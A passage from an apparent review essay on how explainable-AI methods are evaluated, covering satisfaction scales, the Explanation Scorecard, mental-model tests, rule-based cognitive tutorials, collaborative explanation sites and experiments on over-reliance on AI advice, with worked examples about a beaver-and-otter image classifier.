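*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants found explanations with no useful content as satisfying as explanations they could act on, but only the useful ones improved their understanding. The questionnaire was similar to the Hoffman scale but focused on the feeling of satisfaction. The full scale also includes items on usefulness and on when to trust the system, so it might have separated the two kinds of explanation better. But those items also depend on the user's opinion, and users can be very sure of a false idea of when to trust a system.

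Hoffman and colleagues accept much of this. *Measures for explainable AI* notes that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is "piecemeal or flawed". It argues that no single measure is enough, so researchers should also test users' mental models and performance. Ideally, satisfaction would rise and fall with both. This is a sound reply, and it leaves a reasonable use for the scale. Low satisfaction is a quick early warning that something is missing, as it was for the ranger, but researchers need to check what users understood before they can read much into high satisfaction.

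*Beyond Satisfaction* cites a review by Lopes and colleagues, who found that much of the XAI literature evaluates explanations by asking users how satisfied they are, in questionnaires and interviews. Lopes and colleagues thought this method worked better with experts than with lay people, whose satisfaction may not reflect the quality of the explanation.

The 2018 paper is not entirely consistent on this point either. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the most powerful test of a system may be how readily people adopt it, but then observe that many users may adopt one because shallow explanations satisfy them. They also don't say what score is good enough. They point out that a 90 percent success rate would be poor for a carpal tunnel surgeon but miraculous for a spinal surgeon, so whoever sets policy for the work has to choose the threshold.

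In *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues try another approach, the Explanation Scorecard, which ranks explanations on seven levels by how much they help users make sense of the AI for themselves. A saliency map alone is at level 1. Adding examples the AI got right raises the explanation to level 2, and adding examples the AI got wrong raises it to level 3. Level 4 adds the AI's reasoning, and level 5 adds a diagnosis of its failures. They applied the Scorecard to recent XAI papers and found that many systems still offered only low-level explanations.

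The jump to level 3 partly addresses the problem of false explanations, because users can disprove a wrong idea about the AI by seeing where it fails. A photograph of a flat-tailed beaver on a bare bank, labeled as an otter, would make the ranger doubt that the classifier goes by the tail. But a system's score depends only on the highest level of material it provides. A display that gave a false account of the AI's reasoning could still reach level 4, unless the person scoring it knew enough about the AI to object.

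## Testing what users understand and how well they work with the AI, from 2018

Users can be satisfied with a false explanation, so Hoffman and colleagues wanted measures that don't depend on users' opinions. In their 2018 paper on metrics, they propose testing users' mental models and measuring how well the user and the AI perform together. Asking users to predict the AI's next mistake can test their understanding, because overconfidence doesn't help them do it. Joint performance is a more direct measure of whether the system serves its purpose, since organizations buy AI to get work done.

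Testing what users understand can't replace testing how well they work with the AI, or vice versa. Hoffman and colleagues cite work by Berry and Broadbent showing that people can control a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. An operator like this may do fine until the process behaves in a new way.

### Eliciting a mental model

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people say, draw, choose or predict. The 2018 paper lists 11 methods, and the table compares six of them.

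| Method | What the user does | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud | Talks while working | Transcribing and analyzing the recordings | Anything they don't put into words |
| Structured interview | Answers questions about the system | A skilled interviewer | Topics the interviewer doesn't raise |
| Diagram | Draws the system's parts and how they connect | Time to draw and score it | Whether they can use what they know |
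| Nearest neighbor | Picks the description closest to their own idea | Writing the descriptions | Ideas that none of the descriptions fit |
| Glitch detector | Looks for mistakes in an explanation | Writing believable mistakes | Misunderstandings unrelated to those mistakes |
| Prediction | Says what the AI will do in new cases, and why | Choosing the cases and analyzing the reasons | Behavior in other kinds of cases |

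The nearest neighbor method is among the quickest. A researcher could ask the ranger whether her image classifier relies mainly on the tail, the fur, the outline or the surroundings. But someone guessing at random would be right one time in four, and others might recognize the right answer without having thought of it themselves.

Researchers can score a user's diagram or written account by counting how many of an expert's statements it contains. Hoffman and colleagues break an expert's explanation of cruise control into six statements, such as that the control unit calculates the car's speed. A user who gives three of them would score 50 percent for completeness. Adding false statements doesn't lower the score, and every true statement counts equally. A ranger who knew only that her classifier relies on gnawed sticks would score badly, although this is what she most needs to know.

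The methods can also give conflicting results. In a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns, people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions, so the 2018 paper recommends using more than one method. Explaining something also helps people understand it, so participants who have to explain the AI before they work with it may do better than ordinary users would.

To save effort, Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving these tasks to only 10 or 12 representative participants. If people with better mental models also perform better, later studies could measure performance alone. But that sample is too small to justify the shortcut. With 12 participants, a correlation of 0.5 between understanding and performance has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.8, so the result would be consistent with no relationship.

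### A prediction test

A prediction test works only if the researcher chooses the cases carefully. Suppose the ranger has learned that her classifier makes most of its mistakes when an otter is near gnawed sticks or a beaver is on a bare bank. Her colleague knows only that it is right 92 percent of the time. Both look at new photographs and predict whether the classifier will label each one correctly. The researcher hides the classifier's labels, because otherwise the ranger and her colleague could spot a mistake just by recognizing the animal.

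| | Colleague | Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| **100 random photographs** | | |
| Mistakes predicted | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Correct labels predicted | 92 of 92 | 88 of 92 |
| Score | 92% | 94% |
| **20 mistakes and 20 correct labels** | | |
| Mistakes predicted | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Correct labels predicted | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Score | 50% | 85% |

On random photographs, the colleague scores almost as well as the ranger by predicting "correct" every time. In the second set, half the labels are wrong, so the same strategy scores only 50 percent and the ranger does better. Telling the colleague this would not help, because he doesn't know which half is wrong, and random guesses would also average 50 percent.

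Hoffman and colleagues want users to give their confidence and their reasons with each prediction. Suppose another ranger wrongly believes that the classifier fails on blurry photographs, and flags six of its mistakes and six of its correct labels. She also scores 50 percent, but her reasons would show that she has a false theory rather than no theory, and the two problems need different remedies.

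The ranger's knowledge could help her find many more mistakes than her colleague. In a week with 5,000 photographs and 400 mistakes, she would flag about 500 photographs, including 300 of the mistakes. Correcting those 300 would raise accuracy from 92 to 98 percent. Her colleague would find only about 40 mistakes by checking 500 photographs at random.

### Minimum necessary rigor

That estimate assumes the ranger has time to check 500 photographs and never gets one wrong, so researchers also have to measure how well people do the work. The 2018 paper suggests counting how many tasks people complete successfully in a set time, or how many practice cases they need to reach a set standard. Researchers can compare the results with current practice or, as in DARPA's studies, with the same system without its explanations.

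Hoffman (2022) complains in *Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems* that XAI studies often lack appropriate controls and don't report what participants were told. He also thinks many are "over-designed", with overlong sessions and too many conditions, measures and hypotheses. Klein, Hoffman, Clancey and three colleagues call for "minimum necessary rigor" in the title of a 2023 article.

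The same six researchers had given detailed advice the year before in a conference paper, *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems* (Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2022). They insist on realistic tests, with experienced practitioners among the participants and tasks that keep the complications of the real job. They also want someone to study the mental demands of the work before the project starts, and they expect a new tool to make a marked practical difference.

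They are more relaxed about experimental design. They prefer small studies of a few hypotheses to one large experiment, and treat tests of statistical significance as exploratory. They write that if 10 participants show no clear gain, "something is very wrong with the system design".

Their model is a 1993 study by David Klinger and colleagues of a workstation on AWACS, an airborne radar system. Klinger's team found 40 problems with the existing interface and designed a new one. Eighteen operators had only about five hours to learn and use the new interface, after hundreds of hours on the old one, yet their performance was notably better than the earlier performance in archived records. The study had no control group, but relying on archived records was fairly safe here because the operators had much more practice with the old interface. It would be riskier if the operators had tried harder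 because they were in a study.

The advice about 10 participants suits tools that help nearly everyone. Suppose a developer accepts a tool only if at least eight of the 10 do better with it. A tool that helps 95 percent of users would pass about 99 percent of the time, but one that helps 70 percent and hinders the rest would pass only 38 percent of the time. A useless tool, with which people are equally likely to do better or worse, would pass about 5 percent of the time. The developer would therefore reject many moderately useful tools. That may be acceptable to a group that wants a marked improvement, but a study this small gives little evidence about rare, dangerous failures.

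### The Self-Explanation Scorecard

Even a small study requires a working system and practitioners with time to take part. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Non-algorithms for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe two aids that developers can use earlier, the Self-Explanation Scorecard and the stakeholder playbook. The Self-Explanation Scorecard is the original version of the Explanation Scorecard, which the group revised in 2023. The table applies the revised levels to the ranger's classifier.

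| Level | What the system offers | What the ranger gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | No explanation | The label "beaver" |
| 1 | Features | A heat map |
| 2 | Successes | Beavers it labeled correctly |
| 3 | Failures | An otter it labeled a beaver |
| 4 | The AI's reasoning | A rule that gnawed sticks count toward "beaver" |
| 5 | Diagnosis of failures | The reason it confuses otters near sticks with beavers |
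| 6 | Exploration | A way to erase the sticks and see the new label |
| 7 | Interactive adaptation | A way to correct the system, which then improves its model and its explanations |

Hoffman and colleagues used the revised Scorecard to rate 34 systems from published papers. One was a financial fraud detection tool that Jesus and colleagues described in 2021. It used several explanation methods, including SHAP, which divides a model's score among the features that contributed to it. The analyst saw a transaction's details, the model's score, and a list of features. Each feature had a number showing its contribution and a red or green icon showing whether it suggested fraud.

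They put this tool at level 1. An analyst might see that a foreign card had raised the score, for example, but not whether foreign cards often cause false alarms. Also showing some past false alarms would raise the tool to level 3 without changing its calculations. Letting the analyst change the card's country and rerun the model would raise it to level 6.

In the individual ratings, nine systems were at level 1, none at level 5 and 14 at levels 6 and 7. This is better than the group expected, but level 6 is easy to reach. One system qualified by telling loan applicants what would have changed the decision, for instance that they would have been offered the loan if their income were $45,000 instead of $30,000. It ranks above a system that diagnoses its own mistakes, even though an applicant who reads this explanation has not explored anything or seen the system fail.

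The first two raters initially agreed on only about half the systems. With a third rater, they discussed their differences and revised the definitions until they all agreed. Because they changed the Scorecard while rating these papers, their final agreement doesn't show that other people could use it consistently. According to Mueller and colleagues, the original version helped developers recognize their systems' strengths and weaknesses. The 2023 paper does not settle whether higher levels give users better mental models, so a high rating can't replace a prediction test.

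### The stakeholder playbook

Developers also need to know who will want an explanation and what they will want explained. In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) report interviews, averaging 23 minutes, with 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. They drew on the interviews to write a playbook covering nine roles, six of which appear below.

| Role | Some of what they need |
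|---|---|
| Legal professional | The system's biases and limits, and enough understanding to explain it to clients |
| Buyer | Whether the training data suit the data the system will meet in use |
| Trainer | Many edge cases, and ways to tell when one is approaching |
| Evaluator | Access to the developers when the system does something bizarre |
| Policy maker | Demonstrations that include edge cases |
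| End user | A chance to experiment, and explanations that are neither superficial nor too technical |

Only three people explicitly said they wanted to know how the AI works, although the researchers had expected everyone to want better explanations. Many asked about the data instead. They also wanted access to people, especially the system's developers, and one had learned more about a modeling process from a stranger on YouTube than from anyone else. Others wanted technical detail. The researchers attribute these differences partly to people's roles, which often overlap and change.

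Developers can use the playbook to decide whom to ask and what to test. It is weaker evidence of what ordinary users need. The researchers found the participants through their own contacts, and all 18 had postgraduate degrees. Four called themselves end users, but none had that as their main current role. People's accounts of what they need are also opinions, so they share some of the weaknesses of satisfaction ratings.

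### Tests without people

Many machine-learning researchers prefer to evaluate explanations automatically. *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Speith and Langer, 2023) summarizes a widely used 2017 scheme by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim that includes this approach among three types of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation tests experts on their real tasks, such as rangers sorting their own photographs. Human-grounded evaluation tests ordinary people in a general setting, such as volunteers predicting a classifier's labels. Functionally grounded evaluation, the automatic kind, uses only mathematical criteria and involves no people.

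One argument for automatic metrics is that they don't require recruiting participants. A developer can run the same calculation on 50 versions of an explanation overnight and get the same answer next month. Automatic metrics can also test faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output, and users are poorly placed to judge that themselves.

Suppose one heat map marks the tail of the ranger's otter and another marks the sticks. A program erases each marked area in turn and reruns the classifier each time. The label changes only when the sticks are erased, so the second map is more faithful, though the ranger might well have found the first more satisfying. Another test replaces the network's learned settings with random numbers. If the heat map hardly changes, it did not show what the network had learned.

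But a faithful heat map can still mislead people, as the original one misled the ranger. An automatic test would not have detected this, because her mistake depended on what she already believed about beavers.

Speith and Langer report that a model's size is not a reliable measure of how understandable it is, because some large models are easier to understand than smaller ones. Developers often use size as an automatic measure because they assume that people understand smaller models better. Speith and Langer also classified the evaluation methods from an earlier review and found none that measured final outcomes, such as trust or joint performance, without involving people.

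It would make sense to discard unfaithful explanations with automatic tests before testing the rest on people. To check whether a faithfulness score also predicts usefulness, researchers could rank several explanation methods by that score and by how well users predict the AI's mistakes with each method, then compare the two rankings.

### How often researchers test people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched a large database and found 18,254 XAI papers and preprints. Only 253 mentioned testing with people or getting their feedback in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues read these and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the original 18,254, had tested their method on people.

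The real share is probably higher. The search looked for "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "evaluation", "test" or "feedback", but not before "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would be just 7 percent.

Other counts are higher but still low. A survey by Nauta and colleagues, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences evaluated explanations with users. In preparing their Scorecard study, Hoffman and colleagues found that 11 of 165 reports, about 7 percent, described the methods and results of experiments with people. A paper that claims to make AI understandable to people needs such a test, but some other papers may not, for example if they use an existing method to explore data and make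 no claim about users.

Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts as participants. In many, researchers only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one was obviously bad.

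## Teaching users by tutorial and experience, from 2011

Algorithms produced most of the explanations in these studies, such as saliency maps. Since before DARPA's program, some of the same psychologists had been working on an alternative in which people study an AI and write lessons about how it behaves and where it fails. The idea goes back to the experiential user guide in Mueller and Klein's *Improving Users' Mental Models of Intelligent Software Tools* (2011), which was meant to help people understand their software more accurately.

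People need such lessons partly because they expect an AI to think as they do. Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, gives an example from image classifiers. Many of them learn from a standard set of 1,000 categories, which includes more than 100 kinds of dog but no general "dog" category. When such a classifier gets a picture of an unfamiliar dog, it has to name a breed. A user who reads "Chesapeake Bay retriever" may think the classifier is precise and confident, when it had no more general label to give. A sentence of instruction would correct this misunderstanding, but a heat map of the dog would not. Mueller lists training as one of three remedies, along with explainable AI and algorithms that classify more as people do.

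In *Non-algorithms for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Mueller and colleagues describe three ways to produce explanations without an algorithm: the Discovery platform, Collaborative XAI and the cognitive tutorial. They think these could replace algorithmic explanations or add to them.

### Users who explain the AI to each other

The Discovery platform lets users explore an AI's successes and mistakes. One version is a website built around a simple classifier that reads handwritten digits. Mamun's master's thesis, *Investigating the Impact of Online Human Collaboration in Explanation of AI Systems* (2021), used a related website with photographs of hand tools. Each tool appears in ten conditions, such as inside a leafy frame or redrawn as a sketch. For each picture, users can see the classifier's labels, its confidence in them, and whether they are right.

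What one user works out this way usually doesn't reach the next user. Collaborative XAI is a website where users post what they have noticed about an AI and comment on each other's posts. Mamun, Hoffman and Mueller (2021) compare it to StackExchange in *Collaborative Explainable AI*. Users file each post under topics such as "Here's a trick I discovered" or "How can it fool me?" The ranger could use a site like this to tell her colleagues about the gnawed sticks.

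Beginners could mislead each other, but the ones Mamun studied were mostly accurate. Mamun had a group of them browse the hand-tool pictures and post their observations, and two raters checked 79 of their statements against the classifier's results. Both raters judged 66 correct and one incorrect, and at least one rater judged the other 12 partly correct. One user observed, for example, that a blue frame usually went with a wrong label only when the classifier had also mislabeled the unframed picture. The raters agreed that at least 48 of the statements covered many tools or several conditions, whereas a saliency map covers one image. Few posts gave a reason for what the classifier did.

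Mamun then tested whether the posts helped other people. Sixty-nine students answered ten multiple-choice questions about how the classifier would label certain tools in certain conditions. About half could search the posts, and the rest could browse the pictures and results. The students with the posts got 65 percent right and the others 54 percent, in about the same time.

The students with the posts also said they had guessed on 14 percent of questions, compared with 5 percent for the other students. Without the guesses, the scores were 73 and 55 percent. This second comparison overstates the posts' advantage, because it probably leaves out many of the questions for which students could not find a useful post. In another experiment, 43 students rated explanations from both sources and found the posts more satisfying, sufficient, complete and trustworthy.

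Mamun, Alam and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Assessing Satisfaction in and Understanding of a Collaborative Explainable AI (Cxai) System* that Collaborative XAI may offer useful support that the dominant approaches to XAI do not. The two experiments in the thesis cannot establish this, because Mamun compared Collaborative XAI with a collection of examples, not with saliency maps or any other algorithmic explanation. Mamun also tested the website in ideal conditions, where the posts answered every question. A real site would have gaps that users would have to recognize.

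### Writing a cognitive tutorial

A cognitive tutorial is a short lesson, written by people, that teaches users how an AI behaves and where it fails. Its author decides what users most need to know instead of leaving them to come across it. Tutorials can take many forms, including walkthroughs, troubleshooting exercises and cheat sheets. Linja (2023), in *Explicit Rule Learning*, a doctoral dissertation that Mueller supervised, develops a form based on rules. The procedure has five main steps:

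1. Collect the AI's mistakes, surprises and workarounds from interviews, online forums, bug reports and direct use.
2. Choose which of them to teach, favoring those that are common or dangerous, or that reveal something general about the AI.
3. Turn each one into an if-then rule, with its limits and how often it holds.
4. Put the rule on a one-page card, with examples where it applies and where it does not.
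5. Write practice questions, with feedback that tells the learner which rule applied and why.

The author does not need the AI's source code or long experience with it. According to Linja's guidelines, a novice can develop the content within six weeks of starting to use the system.

To write rules for the digit classifier, Linja compared digits it had read correctly with digits it had misread, and found about 20 patterns. For example, the classifier often read a 4 with a closed top as a 9. For each pattern, Linja counted how often it held among 100 digits with the feature and 100 without it. The table paraphrases the lesson for one of the rules.

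| Part of the lesson | What the learner gets |
|---|---|
| Rule | If a 0 has a gap in its circle, the classifier will often read it as a 6 |
| Possible reason | A 0 with a gap looks more like the 6s the classifier learned from |
| Probability | It read 78 of 100 open 0s as 6, and 60 of 100 closed 0s as 0 |
| Where the rule applies | Pictures of open 0s that it read as 6 |
| Where it does not | Pictures of 0s that it read correctly |
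| Practice | A new 0, and a question about how the classifier will read it |
| Feedback | Whether the answer was right, and how the rule applies to this 0 |

### The digit studies

Linja tested the method in four experiments with the digit classifier. Undergraduates took part online for course credit. Each worked with four kinds of confusion, such as between 0s and 6s, and got a different type of training for each. After each training, they predicted how the classifier would read 32 more digits. The classifier had misread half of these, so guessing would score about 50 percent.

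| Study | Students | No training | Examples only | Card only | Practice only | Card and practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | – | 51–56% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 51 | 65% | 69% | – | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 45 | 73% | 81% | – | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 46 | 74% | – | 85% | 88% | 91% |

The first study compared different sets of examples. Participants who saw only digits that the classifier had read correctly scored 51 percent, while those who saw some misread digits, or only misread digits, scored 55 or 56 percent. This slightly supports the Explanation Scorecard, which ranks showing an AI's failures above showing its successes, but participants learned very little from 40 examples of either kind.

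Linja changed the test between studies, so better training does not explain all of the rise from 56 percent in the first study to 92 percent in the third. From the second study on, participants saw 0s that the classifier had read as 6, for example, but no longer saw 6s that it had read as 0. For the third, Linja removed repeated digits and any digit that fit more than one rule. Untrained participants scored 65 percent in the second study and 73 percent in the third, so the test had become easier. Comparisons within each study are fairer, and the full method beat examples by 4 points in the second study and 11 in the third.

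Choosing digits that each fit a single rule probably also helped the people who had learned the rules. Someone who applied the rule about open circles to the 200 digits used to calculate its probabilities would be right about 138 of them, or 69 percent. The other rules may have been more reliable, and learners had two rules for each kind of confusion, but an average of 92 percent still suggests that the test contained fewer exceptions than a user would meet among ordinary digits.

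In the third study, the people who learned from examples saw the same pictures that were on the rule cards, so better pictures do not explain the difference. But these people got no practice. The feedback during practice also explained the rule, so even the "practice only" group learned the rules. To find out how much the rules contribute, Linja would have needed another group that practiced on the same digits and was told only whether each answer was right.

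Adding the card to practice made little difference. It did not raise the average in the second study, and raised it by 5 points in the third and 3 in the fourth, where the difference was not statistically significant. So an author with little time should probably write the practice questions first. Linja suggests that the card could be more useful later, as a reminder while people use the AI. The experiments could not show this, because each test came straight after the training.

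The probabilities on the cards could also mislead people outside the experiment. The classifier read 89 percent of new digits correctly, so it is unlikely to misread 40 percent of ordinary closed 0s. Linja's sample seems to have contained far more mistakes than usual. If half the 0s in it were misread as 6, as in the tests, but only 5 percent are in normal use, a gap in the circle would raise the chance of a misreading from 5 percent to about 16 percent, not 78.

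Users could still use the rule to decide which 0s to check first. But a user who took the card literally would reject most open 0s that the classifier had read correctly. An author can avoid this by calculating the probabilities from a random sample of the cases users will see.

### Predicting a self-driving Tesla

For the fifth study, Linja moved from digits to Tesla's Full Self-Driving, an SAE level 2 system that the driver has to supervise. Linja had no access to the car and based the rules on drivers' social media posts from the first six weeks after Tesla widened the system's release in October 2021. The posts contained 273 statements about particular events, most often about the car's position on the road or its choice of lane.

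One rule was that the car will probably drive down the middle of a residential street without lane markings. Linja suggested that the car might mistake the curbs for the edges of its lane. Another rule was that the car could be timid at stop signs, waiting for every other vehicle to clear the intersection, including those that had arrived after it.

Linja could not count how often each rule held, so the cards instead used a green, yellow or red traffic light that combined how likely an event was with how dangerous it was. Knowing the two separately would help a driver, because a rare but deadly mistake requires constant readiness, unlike a common but harmless one. Posts are also a poor guide to frequency, since people mostly write about drives where something went wrong.

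All 47 students had driver's licenses, but none had driven an autonomous vehicle. Each learned two of four rules and then watched 12 short videos, three for each rule. Each video froze, and the students wrote what they thought the car would do next. Two raters marked the answers. They agreed on 92 percent of them, then discussed the rest.

Linja reports that participants scored "30% higher" on rules they had learned than on rules they had not, a statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that the lessons taught people something about the car. It does not show that stating a rule works better than showing videos of the car's mistakes, because no group saw only the videos.

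Supervising the car is also harder than taking the test, because a driver has to notice important details without help and then take over in time. Linja added text and outlines to some of the test videos to point out such details, such as a vehicle approaching from the left.

Participants also rated their trust in the automation three times. The table shows the average ratings, where higher means more trust. The dissertation is inconsistent about whether the top of the scale is 5 or 6.

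| | Before the study | After training | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.07 | 2.87 | 2.70 |
| Above-average test scores | 3.03 | 2.99 | 2.73 |
| Below-average test scores | 3.11 | 2.75 | 2.68 |

Trust fell significantly over the study. Linja expected this, because the lessons showed the car's failures, and suggests that showing more successes might restore it. Another likely cause is that half the test covered rules participants had not learned. Some said this surprised them, although the instructions had mentioned it. Participants who did better on the test lost slightly less trust, but the relationship between trust and test scores was not significant.

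The lost trust may not need restoring, since someone who has learned that the car drives down the middle of unmarked streets should trust it less there. Linja could have asked participants how far they would trust the car on each kind of road, to check whether they had become warier of it only on unmarked streets or in general. Of 13 participants who gave interviews, five said the training had made them less likely to buy such a car, four said more likely, and four said it had made no difference.

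### Updates, and mistakes without a rule

A lesson about an AI can become wrong as soon as its developers change it. Linja proposes new cards that show the old behavior beside the new, and expects them to be easy to write. That may be true once somebody knows what has changed. An author could check the digit classifier after each update by rerunning the same 200 digits to see whether the rates still held. For the car, the author would have to wait for drivers to run into the new behavior and post about it, and meanwhile people would be relying on the old lesson.

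Linja also drafted rules for other products but did not test them. One was that ChatGPT users should split a question with several parts before asking it, because the system might fail to connect the parts. Chatbots have since become much better at such questions, so following the rule now would often waste effort.

Lessons are harder to write when an AI's mistakes follow no rule that a person can see. Linja could describe the digit classifier's mistakes in terms of gaps and closed tops because people can easily see those features. Mueller's comparison of human and machine vision gives some reason to think that other classifiers' mistakes will be harder to describe. For example, people can recognize an object from an outline or against an unfamiliar background, but either can cause a classifier to make mistakes. A lesson's author may find the condition that causes trouble, as Mamun's beginners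 did with the frames, and still be unable to say which pictures it will affect.

Even the digit classifier made many mistakes that the lessons did not cover. Ten digits allow 90 ways of mistaking one for another, and the eight rules dealt with four. Some confusions are much more common than others, so a few more cards might cover most mistakes. But Linja did not report what share of the classifier's mistakes the rules could predict, and a lesson's author would need to know that before telling users that they understood the classifier. A lesson should also include the AI's overall error rate, so that learners do not assume it is right whenever no rule applies.

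The experiments don't show how well the method would work for experienced users or for people at work. Linja suggests that experts could skip the practice questions and learn about rarer events, such as roadworks where both directions of traffic share one lane. In *Beyond Algorithms*, Mamun, Novak and Salwei extend cognitive tutorials and Collaborative XAI to patients, caregivers and clinicians. They offer two short vignettes and a design guide, and draw on other researchers' findings that patients prefer explanations through conversation. A test in a clinic could compare staff who had taken a tutorial with staff who had spent the same time looking at examples. A month later, preferably after the AI had been updated, researchers could check which group caught more of its mistakes.

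## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions, 2019 to 2026

Linja tested whether lessons help people predict what an AI will do. Researchers outside the group have more often asked whether explanations help people make better decisions when an AI advises them.

Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Over-reliance is accepting an AI's wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting its right advice. Suppose the ranger and her classifier work through 100 difficult photographs. Alone, she would name 82 animals correctly and the classifier 80. The table shows how she might do with the classifier's labels alone and with both labels and heat maps. It assumes that she names the right animal whenever she overrules a wrong label.

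| | Labels only | Labels and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels she accepts | 74 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Wrong labels she accepts | 8 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 65% |
| Animals named correctly | 74 + 12 = 86 | 79 + 7 = 86 |

In both cases, the ranger and the classifier achieve complementary performance. The heat maps make her more willing to accept any label, so she rejects five fewer correct labels but also catches five fewer wrong ones. Her total number of correct decisions stays the same, so a researcher who looked only at that total would think the heat maps had no effect.

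### The combined results

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people classified things such as loan applications or images. People given an AI's advice with an explanation did much better than people with no help (an effect size of 0.52, on the same scale as Cohen's d), but only slightly better than people given the advice alone (0.09). If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means that a random person given explanations would outscore a random person given only the advice about 53 percent of the time.

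Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or selective reporting. In the comparison with advice alone, the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, while in studies with a low risk it was 0.05 and not statistically significant.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag suggests that explanations may help only when they suit the task, much as Hoffman, Miller and colleagues had argued in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*. The meta-analysis does not test this idea, because it compares explanations by type and not by how well they suited the task.

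An earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). Neither providing explanations nor showing the AI's confidence significantly changed this. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to both.

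Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the combination usually outperformed both (effect size 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
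| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, an organization that cuts staff training because it has bought an AI loses much of the benefit of having people check the AI's work, as Hawley argued about the Patriot crews.

### Explanations that persuade

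Early experiments seemed more encouraging. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, list eight in which explanations improved people's performance, but point out that the AI alone would have done better. In one, by Lai and colleagues, people judging hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with help from the AI, which was right 87 percent of the time on its own. The explanations may have helped only by persuading people to follow an AI that was usually right.

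Bansal and colleagues therefore used AIs about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a test question.

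On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. Together they were right 89 percent of the time when people saw the AI's confidence, and 88 percent when the AI also highlighted words supporting its answer. In all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. On the beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead helped people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were obvious.

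Explanations written by people did not solve the problem. For some participants, a researcher chose which phrases to highlight in the reviews, but these highlights did not significantly improve on the computer's. A researcher also adapted the arguments for the law school questions from a test preparation book. The psychologists could reply that each explanation was still a finished message about a single answer, and that nobody had taught participants where the AI tended to fail. But the result is a reason not to assume that an explanation is better because a person wrote it.

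Many people may not think much about the explanations. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to make them think more: having them decide before seeing the AI's advice, making them wait 30 seconds for it, and showing it only on request. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to replace 75 percent of the time. The table shows how well participants identified that ingredient.

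| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation, plus a prompt to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over-reliance | – | 64% | 48% |

The prompts reduced over-reliance, but people given wrong advice still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. If a quarter of the advice was wrong, the figures imply that accuracy with correct advice fell from about 72 to 67 percent, so people also seem to have rejected more of it.

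Buçinca and colleagues found that participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. This is another reason not to judge explanations by user satisfaction alone. The prompts also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. Such prompts might therefore be least useful to the employees who are most inclined to accept the AI's advice without thinking.

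### Making answers easier to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that over-reliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of being right, so an explanation should help if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

They tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

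Highlighting the path noticeably reduced over-reliance in large mazes, but not in small or medium ones. Writing the path as a list of directions did not help, since following the list was laborious. People also relied less on wrong advice when they earned 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent. In the most extreme version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

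The blue path counts against the claim that an algorithm cannot deliver a finished explanation, because it helped people without any conversation and without teaching them anything general about the AI. But it worked because the program could already identify where the path broke the rules. A real AI that could detect its mistakes this reliably could discard the bad answer instead of showing it.

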